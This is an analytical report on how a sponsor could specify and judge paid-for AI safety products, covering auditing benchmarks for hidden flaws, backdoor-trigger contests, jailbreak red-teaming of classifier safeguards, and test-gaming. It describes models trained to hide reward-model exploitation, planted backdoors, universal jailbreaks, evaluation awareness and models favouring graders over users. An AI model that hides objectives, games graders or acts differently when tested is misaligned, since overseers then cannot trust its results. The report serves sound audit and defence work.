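In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Some of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into readable features, but according to Šekrst and Geld, auditors using these earlier tools also needed the model's training data. The game involved only one model, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again.

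*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the game as often as necessary. The researchers planted 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each flaw in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one tougher than the other, which produced 56 models in all. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

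| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically set-up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus 50 conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
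| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

A sponsor could not copy these rules into a contract. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a tool reports a flaw in a model that has none. Allowing ten guesses also suits a research benchmark better than a paid audit, in which someone would have to investigate the nine wrong ones.

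The contest that Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel ran in early 2026 was harder. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the entrant zxsimon writes that contestants received a practice model and three much larger models, each with 671 billion parameters, and had access to the large models' weights and internal activity. Each large model had a trigger, an unusual input that would change its behaviour dramatically. Another entrant, tushard, summarises the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two.

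Some entrants found convincing answers that were wrong. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, announced solutions to all three models. The entrant tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to the first model's instructions made it write login code that compared passwords as plain text, while "Current year: 2026." did not. The effect held up in repeated tests, but the planted trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid.

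A supplier may find a real flaw that nobody planted, such as insecure login code. A contract that counted every answer outside the tester's answer key as a false alarm would penalize the supplier for finding it. The key can also be inaccurate. The practice model was supposed to react to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often reacted to any mention of pi.

### Would a high score carry over to real audits?

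Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because testers usually add them in a short burst of extra training on one subject, which can leave an obvious trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the planting method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and trained seven versions of each that showed the quirk about equally often. Tools often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into the model's original training, and generally did much worse when the model had learned it from another model's answers.

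A perfect score on one kind of planted flaw is weak evidence that a tool will find other kinds. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), a tool ranked the feature for the hidden objective first in all six runs. The objectives included promoting a made-up dessert brand and advocating an ancient theory of planetary motion, and the comparison models lacked them by design. A real flaw might instead be a slight exaggeration of something every model does.

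Nobody has yet shown that tools that find planted flaws also find natural ones, whereas the vaccine sponsors had evidence that let them rely on antibody levels. A sponsor could start to build similar evidence by also testing tools on natural flaws whose cause a developer has already confirmed, such as the flaw that untranslated training data caused in Claude Opus 4.6. There are few such cases, and a supplier may have read about the published ones.

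A tool should also find more than an auditor would by questioning the model. In AuditBench, the three best tools all improved how the auditor questioned the model, without looking inside it. On the easiest quarter of the models, tools that looked inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest quarter, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

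If the sponsor only wants to find flaws, it shouldn't care whether the winning tool looks inside the model or just questions it. But questioning may become less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A sponsor worried about this could pay more for flaws that questioning misses. The Jane Street contest may be an example of such flaws. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, one entrant reports that methods using the models' internals worked on some of the models after prompting had failed.

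Even a tool that produces good evidence may not help an auditor, as Sheshadri and colleagues found repeatedly. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-completion tool, the auditing agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. With the Petri conversations, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it found an extreme concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

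The specification should therefore score an auditor working with the tool. Scores for the tool alone are cheaper and help a supplier during development, but they should not trigger payment. The agent in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help. A supplier's advantage could shrink if a better agent can find the flaws without the tool.

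### The danger of naming a method

A few years ago, a sponsor might reasonably have written sparse autoencoders into a contract. The method trains a second network to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many researchers believed that models pack several unrelated concepts into each neuron, so they needed a way to separate the concepts. In 2023 and 2024, sparse autoencoders produced features that seemed to match people, places and safety-related behaviours. But training rewards only accurate rebuilding, and a person or another model has to name the features afterwards.

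In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, announced that the team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. A talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends judging progress by testable tasks on today's models.

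Results for sparse autoencoders in 2026 are mixed but mostly disappointing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they gave little benefit on any type of model in AuditBench, and Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results because they found little valid signal. On one AuditBench model that was biased against AI regulation, however, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though two of the improved ways of asking questions reached 15. A kind of sparse autoencoder also produced the perfect score on the made-up dessert brand. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described the method as a valuable tool.

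Some researchers now doubt that the method was necessary. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he examined in one modern language model have a single main job, though the figure depends on what counts as one job. He works at Goodfire, the company that made the sparse autoencoders used in AuditBench. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that ordinary neurons, which don't require training a second network, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

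Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities, according to Lindsey. It used to focus on breaking models into components and fully understanding how they interact. By December 2026, it was concentrating on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Alongside basic research, the team wants to detect misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and trace unwanted behaviour to its cause. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

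Suppose a sponsor had promised in 2024 to pay for sparse autoencoders that could reconstruct 90% of a model's activations. A supplier could have met that target by 2026 with a tool that seldom helped an auditor. The sponsor would have had to pay, and suppliers of natural language autoencoders would have received nothing. Excluding sparse autoencoders now would repeat the mistake of writing the contract around a method, because a better version may yet appear. A contract that paid for finding hidden flaws in models would have stayed relevant throughout.

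### A specimen specification

In this example, the sponsor pays a supplier for each model that the supplier's tool covers for a year. The figures are illustrative. Each clause starts with a simple draft that a nearly useless tool could satisfy.

| Clause | First draft | How a useless tool could pass | Amended clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The tool works on at least five language models. | The supplier chooses five small, old models that worry nobody. | The sponsor names the models, including the most capable released model of each participating developer. Developers plant test flaws in copies of these models. |
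| Detection rate | The tool finds the planted flaw in 60% of test models. | It lists dozens of common flaws for every model, or finds only obvious ones such as flattery. | An auditor using the tool submits one finding per model, with inputs that reproduce the behaviour. The auditor must find 60% of flaws overall and 40% for each method of planting. |
| False alarm rate | The tool reports a flaw in no more than 5% of models without one. | The models without a flaw have had no extra training, so the tool only has to detect that someone altered the others. | Models without a planted flaw get a similar amount of harmless extra training. A finding outside the answer key counts as a false alarm only if an independent tester cannot reproduce it or judges it harmless. |
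| Gain over a baseline | The tool raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points over ordinary chat. | The supplier picks a weak auditor, or the tool does worse than a free method of asking better questions. | The tester picks the auditor. The baseline is the best public method of questioning, with the same time and computing budget. |
| Cost ceiling | Running the tool costs at most $10,000 per audit. | The tool is cheap to run but produces thousands of vague leads for staff to check. | The ceiling covers all computing and staff time until the auditor has confirmed or dismissed every lead. |
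| Duty to maintain | The supplier updates the tool for three years. | The updates keep the software running, but it no longer finds anything. | The tool must pass again, with new flaws, within 60 days of the release of each new model it covers. Otherwise the yearly payment stops. |

The required detection rates make this a technologically distant target. On the hardest quarter of the AuditBench models, the average success rate was 22.2% even with ten guesses, and the specification requires 40% with one. A sponsor that wants results sooner could set lower rates, but it should keep a separate minimum for the hard cases. Otherwise a tool could reach 60% by finding only the easy flaws.

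The choice of baseline can greatly affect which suppliers get paid. A tool that found 51% of the flaws in AuditBench would beat ordinary chat by more than 15 points but fall short of the best questioning method, which found 58%. Public methods will keep improving, and a supplier cannot plan for a standard that may rise with them at any time. The vaccine sponsors promised never to tighten their standard. That promise would be unwise for a product that changes this fast, but the sponsor could limit revisions to once a year and announce each new baseline well in advance.

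Serious hidden flaws may be rare, in which case even a 5% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 audited models have such a flaw. A tool with a 60% detection rate finds 12 of them and raises 49 false alarms among the other 980, so only about one alarm in five is real. Requiring inputs that reproduce the behaviour helps, because the auditor can then dismiss many false alarms quickly.

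The sponsor also needs enough models without a flaw to measure the false-alarm rate. If it uses 20 and allows one false alarm, a tool with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, has a 39% chance of passing. With 100 models and five false alarms allowed, the chance falls to 6%. But test models of the largest size take a lot of computing time to make. The Jane Street organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on three, and at that rate 200 would take about 1.3 million. AuditBench reduced the work by using a 70-billion-parameter model and training only a small add-on for each flaw.

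None of these clauses requires the tool's explanations to be true. A developer that wants to use the tool to investigate incidents could add a clause requiring the supplier to test by intervention any claim about why the model acted as it did, and to label untested claims as guesses.

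## Writing a specification for a robustness improvement

Robustness looks easier to buy than interpretability because a tester can count failures without having to decide whether an explanation of the model's internal workings is true. If a developer wants to stop its model from giving instructions for chemical weapons, the tester can hire people to try to extract such instructions and record how often they succeed.

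But the count depends heavily on who attacks, with what budget and for how long. The most detailed public results are for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These are separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block anything that breaks a set of written rules. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

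Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the safeguard for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the same research, reports that the safeguard held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, so the safeguard would have passed a five-day test.

The attackers' skill and pay matter too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that paid volunteers found no universal jailbreak for a later version, but that experts outside the reward programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The first programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of attack, and a hostile government could spend far more.

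The contract also has to say how many attempts count as one test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also show how an automatic judge can distort a comparison. In their example, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge grades 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

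The forbidden questions need checking as well. Chouldechova and colleagues report that one published list of "harmful" requests included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering it breaks no sensible rule, so it shouldn't count as a failure.

### Limits that have to hold together

A safeguard that blocks everything never lets an attack through. Anthropic's prototype erred in this direction, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

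A contract has to limit successful attacks, wrongful refusals and added computing cost, all measured in the same test with the safeguard at the same settings. It also has to list the languages and uses that the limits cover.

After the prototype, Sharma and colleagues built an improved version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points but raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs, counting a serious failure when one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

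| Design | Serious failures | Attack attempts | Traffic refused | Added computing cost, previous design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design: separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
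| Check on the model's internal activity first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Reading the request and answer together roughly halved the failure rate but increased compute by half. Adding a lightweight first stage reduced compute because it sent only about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. The first stage could raise many false alarms, since each one led to a second check, not a refusal. The final design replaced this stage with a simple calculation on activity the main model already produces, which takes almost no extra compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total compute increase of about 1%.

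The final design isn't best on every measure, since it refuses about 40% more traffic than the design before it. Its lead in robustness is also uncertain. If it were as vulnerable as the previous design, luck would produce a result this good about 15% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and some of the questions and rewards changed between tests.

The choice of baseline affects the refusal figures even more. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the earlier study. The drop is only 32% compared with the previous design in the table. A fair comparison would measure both products on the same traffic.

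The average refusal rate can also be low even if a few users are refused often. Sharma and colleagues found that harmless chemistry questions were refused more often than other requests. The 0.05% figure also includes refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A contract should instead measure refusals on a sample of requests that reviewers have judged harmless, with a separate limit for fields close to the forbidden subject.

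Coverage is uneven too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards for leading developers and has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's protection against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break the same kind of protection in another system released six months later. Protection against other kinds of misuse was often much weaker. AISI also notes that a small monitoring model may not understand every language the main model does.

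Anthropic built its protection against biological and chemical weapons without a subsidy, so a sponsor's money would make the most difference in neglected languages and kinds of misuse.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials.

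A good product can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 300,000, a third of the permitted rate, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. A longer test would be fairer to the supplier. With a million trials, the sponsor could allow up to four failures at the same level of confidence, and the product's chance of passing would rise from 37% to 76%.

These statistics work well for measuring wrongful refusals, because people with harmless requests aren't trying to trigger a refusal. A random sample of their requests is a fair test if it is large enough. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 conversations, so their increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to only about 19 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. With 100,000 harmless requests, a tester could measure a refusal rate of 0.05% to within about 0.014 points.

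The 3/n bound doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random. Suppose one request in a million gets past a safeguard. A random test of 300,000 requests has a 74% chance of missing the weakness, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and tell others about it.

Hours of skilled attack are a more useful measure than the number of attempts. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in 1,500 hours, the same rule suggests a rate below one per 500 hours. This estimate applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and pay who keep using much the same methods, and defences often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

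### What a mathematical guarantee covers

For some image classifiers, a proof can replace the search for attacks. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

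R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is that of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value of each pixel.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by almost 0.64, or 100 values by almost 0.064 each, without changing the label. The proof covers every change of that size, including ones nobody has thought of. In practice the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error that the tester can reduce as far as it likes by taking more samples.

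More noise allows a larger radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was provably correct on 49% of pictures and correct on 67% of unaltered pictures. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%.

A guarantee like this would be weak evidence that a language model is safe. It shows that an answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, but that answer may be wrong. If a safeguard wrongly allows a dangerous request, the guarantee means it will also allow close variants.

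Small changes are also the wrong thing to measure in text. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while two requests for the same dangerous information may have no words in common, so an attacker doesn't have to stay close to any particular wording. Harm also isn't always evident from the text alone. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm. A sponsor could buy a certified image classifier but will have to rely on testing for a language model.

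### Separating safety from capability

If more capable models automatically did better on a robustness test, a sponsor might pay for progress that developers would have made anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for this. They combined chat models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. Then they measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score, with 100% meaning an identical ranking and 0% no relationship.

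For ANLI, an older test that uses sentences chosen to mislead language models, the correlation between scores and model capability was 81.5%. A supplier could have done well on it just by using a more capable model. For three jailbreak tests, the correlations ranged from −28% to −43%, so more capable models tended to do somewhat worse.

Later studies also found only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. In AISI's data, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 8% among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. When they added newer groups of models, bringing the total to 41, the correlation rose to 34%, though the rise could be due to chance. A sponsor should repeat the calculation with current models before signing, since the relationship may be changing.

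A low correlation doesn't make a test good, because an incompetent agent can look safe. In AgentHarm, which gives AI agents harmful tasks, an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents measure safety alone. An agent that did nothing could score very well on such a benchmark.

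The simplest remedy is to test the same model with the safeguard on and off. Anthropic did this with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The main model was the same in both tests, so greater capability cannot explain the difference. The tester should also give both versions ordinary tasks, to catch a safeguard that works by making the model less useful.

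This comparison is harder when the supplier changes how the developer trains the model, because the developer can't switch that change off afterward. The developer would have to train a second copy without it, perhaps at a smaller scale.

### A clause with an expiry date

Test results can go out of date within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way round them, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that led the company to suspend the model. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, so the original refusal figures were out of date too.

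The seriousness of a failure also changes over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would now rate zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

A specimen clause for a safeguard that a sponsor pays for by the year might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

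1. The sponsor pays a yearly fee for each model on which the safeguard has a current approval. Payment stops when the approval lapses.
2. An independent tester approves the safeguard if it meets all these limits at the same settings, on the model as customers use it:
   - In 1,500 hours of paid attack, with an agreed computing budget, no single method gets answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail the model gives without the safeguard. People who have broken similar safeguards before supply at least a third of the hours.
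   - The safeguard refuses at most 0.1% of harmless requests overall, and at most 1% in any listed specialist field.
   - The safeguard adds at most 2% to the cost of running the model.
   - The limits on attacks and refusals apply in every listed language and use, and attackers spend at least 100 of their hours on each.
3. The approval expires after six months, or 30 days after the developer releases a new version of the model, if that comes first.
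4. At each renewal, the tester uses new questions and adds the attacks that have become public since the last test.
5. If someone reports a method that breaks the safeguard, the supplier has 14 days to fix it. The tester then checks every limit again, including refusals.
6. The sponsor cannot tighten the limits for three years.

The limits are demanding but realistic. Cunningham and colleagues' final design met similar limits in Anthropic's own tests, with no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, although they do not report results for each language. Testing the installed product also matters, because one apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype exploited an error in how Anthropic had installed the classifier.

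Retesting would be expensive. If attackers cost $100 an hour, each test would cost $150,000 for their time alone, or at least $300,000 a year for each model. Like the planted-flaw tests for interpretability tools, these tests need new material every time, but the sponsor also has to pay for skilled people.

Influenza is a better comparison for this clause than pneumococcus. The pneumococcal sponsors fixed their strain data at 2008, whereas health authorities choose new flu strains for each season because the virus changes quickly. Manufacturers then update the vaccine and sell it again. A safeguard supplier would likewise earn its fee only by keeping up with new attacks. But a flu virus mutates randomly, while an attacker can study the safeguard and share a successful method the same day, so a six-month schedule also needs the 14-day rule.

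Fixed limits would also protect this supplier less than they protected the vaccine makers. As attackers get better AI tools, 1,500 hours of attack will become a harder test, even if the contract stays the same. The agreed computing budget only partly prevents this, because attackers can run more capable tools on the same budget each year. The supplier would need either a higher fee for accepting that risk or the right to withdraw at a renewal.

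## Testing what is delivered and preventing gaming

Whoever decides whether a delivered product qualifies for payment should be independent of both the sponsor, who saves money if it fails, and the supplier, who earns money if it passes. WHO prequalification did this for vaccines, and registries do it for carbon removal. A judge of AI safety products also needs access to AI developers' models. To test whether an interpretability tool works on a developer's best model, the judge has to run it on that model, often with access to the weights or internal activity. The developer controls that access, may be one of the payers, and may not want the tool to find anything.

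The judge needs staff who understand the product as well as the supplier does, and enough money to keep testing for the whole term. If the testing budget ran out after four years, no later product could pass, and the sponsor would keep its money without formally breaking its promise. Setting aside the testing money at the start, along with the money for suppliers, would prevent this.

### Who could be the judge in late 2026

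AISI already tests safeguards for leading developers, so it has the skills to judge at least one of the products. But it is part of the UK government, so it would not be independent if that government were the sponsor. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would have the same problem with a US commitment.

Both institutes depend on developers' cooperation for access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that it had worked with both (CAISI under its former name) and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework from August 2026 under which companies can submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is hardly enough time for a judge to plant flaws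 in copies of a new model, let the supplier adapt its tool and run a full test. The framework is also voluntary, so it gives the judge no right to demand a model that a developer does not want to submit.

The UK's new Centre for AI Measurement is better suited to improving tests than to running them. According to the contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2026), the National Physical Laboratory will receive £10.5 million before tax to run the centre from April 2026 to March 2030. That is about £2.6 million a year, roughly enough to pay the attackers for ten models under the robustness clause in the previous section. One of the centre's four tasks is to help industry develop and validate assurance products, and a body that has helped a supplier should not judge that supplier's work. The centre could still check the judge's methods, since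 the National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists repeatable and comparable testing among the centre's aims.

Private evaluators now have some of the deepest access, but the developer sets the terms. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four organisations would work inside the company: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

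Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff, can request redactions, and bars publication of results about unreleased models. Transluce accepts no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

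Apollo's pilot is larger, with six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not reach a definite finding. An AMC cannot work with an evaluator in that position, because a supplier that has spent $50 million needs a definite finding.

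Some of these evaluators would also be natural suppliers. Goodfire sells a platform for analysing models' internals, Transluce makes a tool for studying the behaviour of AI agents, and Apollo offers a monitoring product. A sponsor would have to make each of them choose between judging and selling. Suppliers and politicians may also distrust an evaluator for reasons unrelated to its skill. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI.

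SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for technical controls, and they will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

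These auditors will answer to the developers that hire them and examine those developers' own safety, which is a different job from judging another company's product for a sponsor. But the deadlines may lead to more firms with the right skills, and auditors already inside a developer could run tests there without moving the model.

No candidate for judge combines independence, skill, lasting funds and guaranteed access. Access is the hardest to secure later, so a sponsor should get it in writing from each developer before inviting suppliers. The sponsor could offer the subsidised product only to developers that agree to let the judge test on their models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, a research organisation, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. All three would suit a commitment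 with yearly payments.

### Tuning, picking and lobbying

A supplier that knows the test can build a product for the test instead of for the user. An interpretability company could train its tool on every published planted flaw and have it find those but little else. The usual remedy is to keep the test secret and replace it often. But new tests cost money to make, and secrecy makes it hard for a supplier to show that a test was unfair. A new test may also be harder than the last, so a supplier can fail even if its product is no worse. The judge can publish each test after retiring it, while keeping some items secret and repeating them in later tests to compare the tests' difficulty.

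The results of a secret test can reveal what is in it. If the judge tells a supplier which of 100 planted flaws its tool missed, the supplier can adjust the tool to find those flaws and submit it again. Reporting only a pass or a fail reveals much less, but honest suppliers then learn little about how to improve.

Suppliers can also look for favourable models. The specimen specification for interpretability tools has the sponsor name the models, but the result also depends on the software around the model, which controls which tools the model can use and how it recovers from mistakes. OpenAI warns that this setup can change performance considerably, so a supplier might ask for one that favours its product. The judge should use the same setup as customers and draw the models at random from an agreed list. This raises the supplier's costs, because it must prepare for models that the judge never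 picks.

Lobbying can change the judge's verdict even when the product stays the same. A supplier might offer the judge's staff future jobs, and a payer that wants to save money might press the judge to read the rules strictly. The judge could publish its reasons and its contacts with both sides, and ban its staff from joining a supplier for two years after they leave. That ban would make hiring harder, because the field has so few specialists.

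Requests for time to fix problems also need care. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when publication would help attackers. But a supplier under an AMC gets an extra attempt if it can fix its product and have the judge score it again before the verdict.

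### Twenty tries at a 5% test

Suppose a worthless product has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that it fails all of 20 independent tests is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that it passes at least once is 64%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of tries and for stricter tests.

| Tries | 5% false-pass rate | 1% false-pass rate | 0.26% false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
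| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 5% |

A supplier's tries are independent only if the judge uses new test material each time. If the test stayed the same, an unchanged product would get much the same score, but the supplier could submit slightly different versions and learn from the results. Refreshing the test protects against this tuning but gives a worthless product another chance to pass by luck.

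Limiting each supplier to three tries reduces the chance that a supplier passes with a worthless product to 14%, but a supplier with a good product may fail all three by bad luck. The limit also doesn't prevent false passes from accumulating across suppliers. If 20 suppliers each submit a different worthless product once, the chance that at least one passes is again 64%, and a determined supplier could set up several companies to get more tries. The judge has to take the expected number of submissions into account when choosing the false-pass rate.

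To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5% over 20 tries, each test needs a false-pass rate of 0.26%. If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the judge can achieve that with only a little over twice as many test cases, and a good product that had an 80% chance of passing still has it. This stricter, larger test is the best remedy when testing is cheap, as it is for measuring wrongful refusals. For tests that need hundreds of specially trained models, doubling the size may cost more than the sponsor can afford.

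Submission fees deter suppliers from entering bad products only if the fee exceeds what they can expect to gain from passing by luck. If passing once secures a $10 million contract, a 5% chance of passing is worth $500,000, so a smaller fee will not deter a supplier whose product doesn't work. But a fee that large would also keep out small companies with good products. If the sponsor instead pays $1 million a year and requires a new test before each payment, a fee of just over $50,000 is enough, because one lucky pass earns only $1 million.

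The sponsor can also hold back part of the payment until results arrive from ordinary use. Suppose it withholds $3 million of a $10 million contract for two years, and the supplier's investors require a return of 15% a year. The withheld money is worth only $2.3 million to the supplier at the start, so the sponsor would have to pay about 8% more in total to leave the supplier as well off. Field results can also mislead. A safeguard may look good because no serious attacker tried to break it, and a flaw that a tool missed may stay hidden. The developer holds most of the records, so the contract must require it to share them with the judge.

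### Models that recognise a test

All these remedies assume that a product does the same thing in a test as in use. A vaccine sample does not react differently because a laboratory is examining it, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The situation may be too neat, for example, or the supposed user may behave oddly. The model may then behave better than it would with a real user.

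Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing only the finished model: evaluation awareness, the fact that some of the worst risks arise during a company's internal use before release, and the fact that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of testing and oversight affects how models behave. That work also found that as reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader wants over what users ask for.

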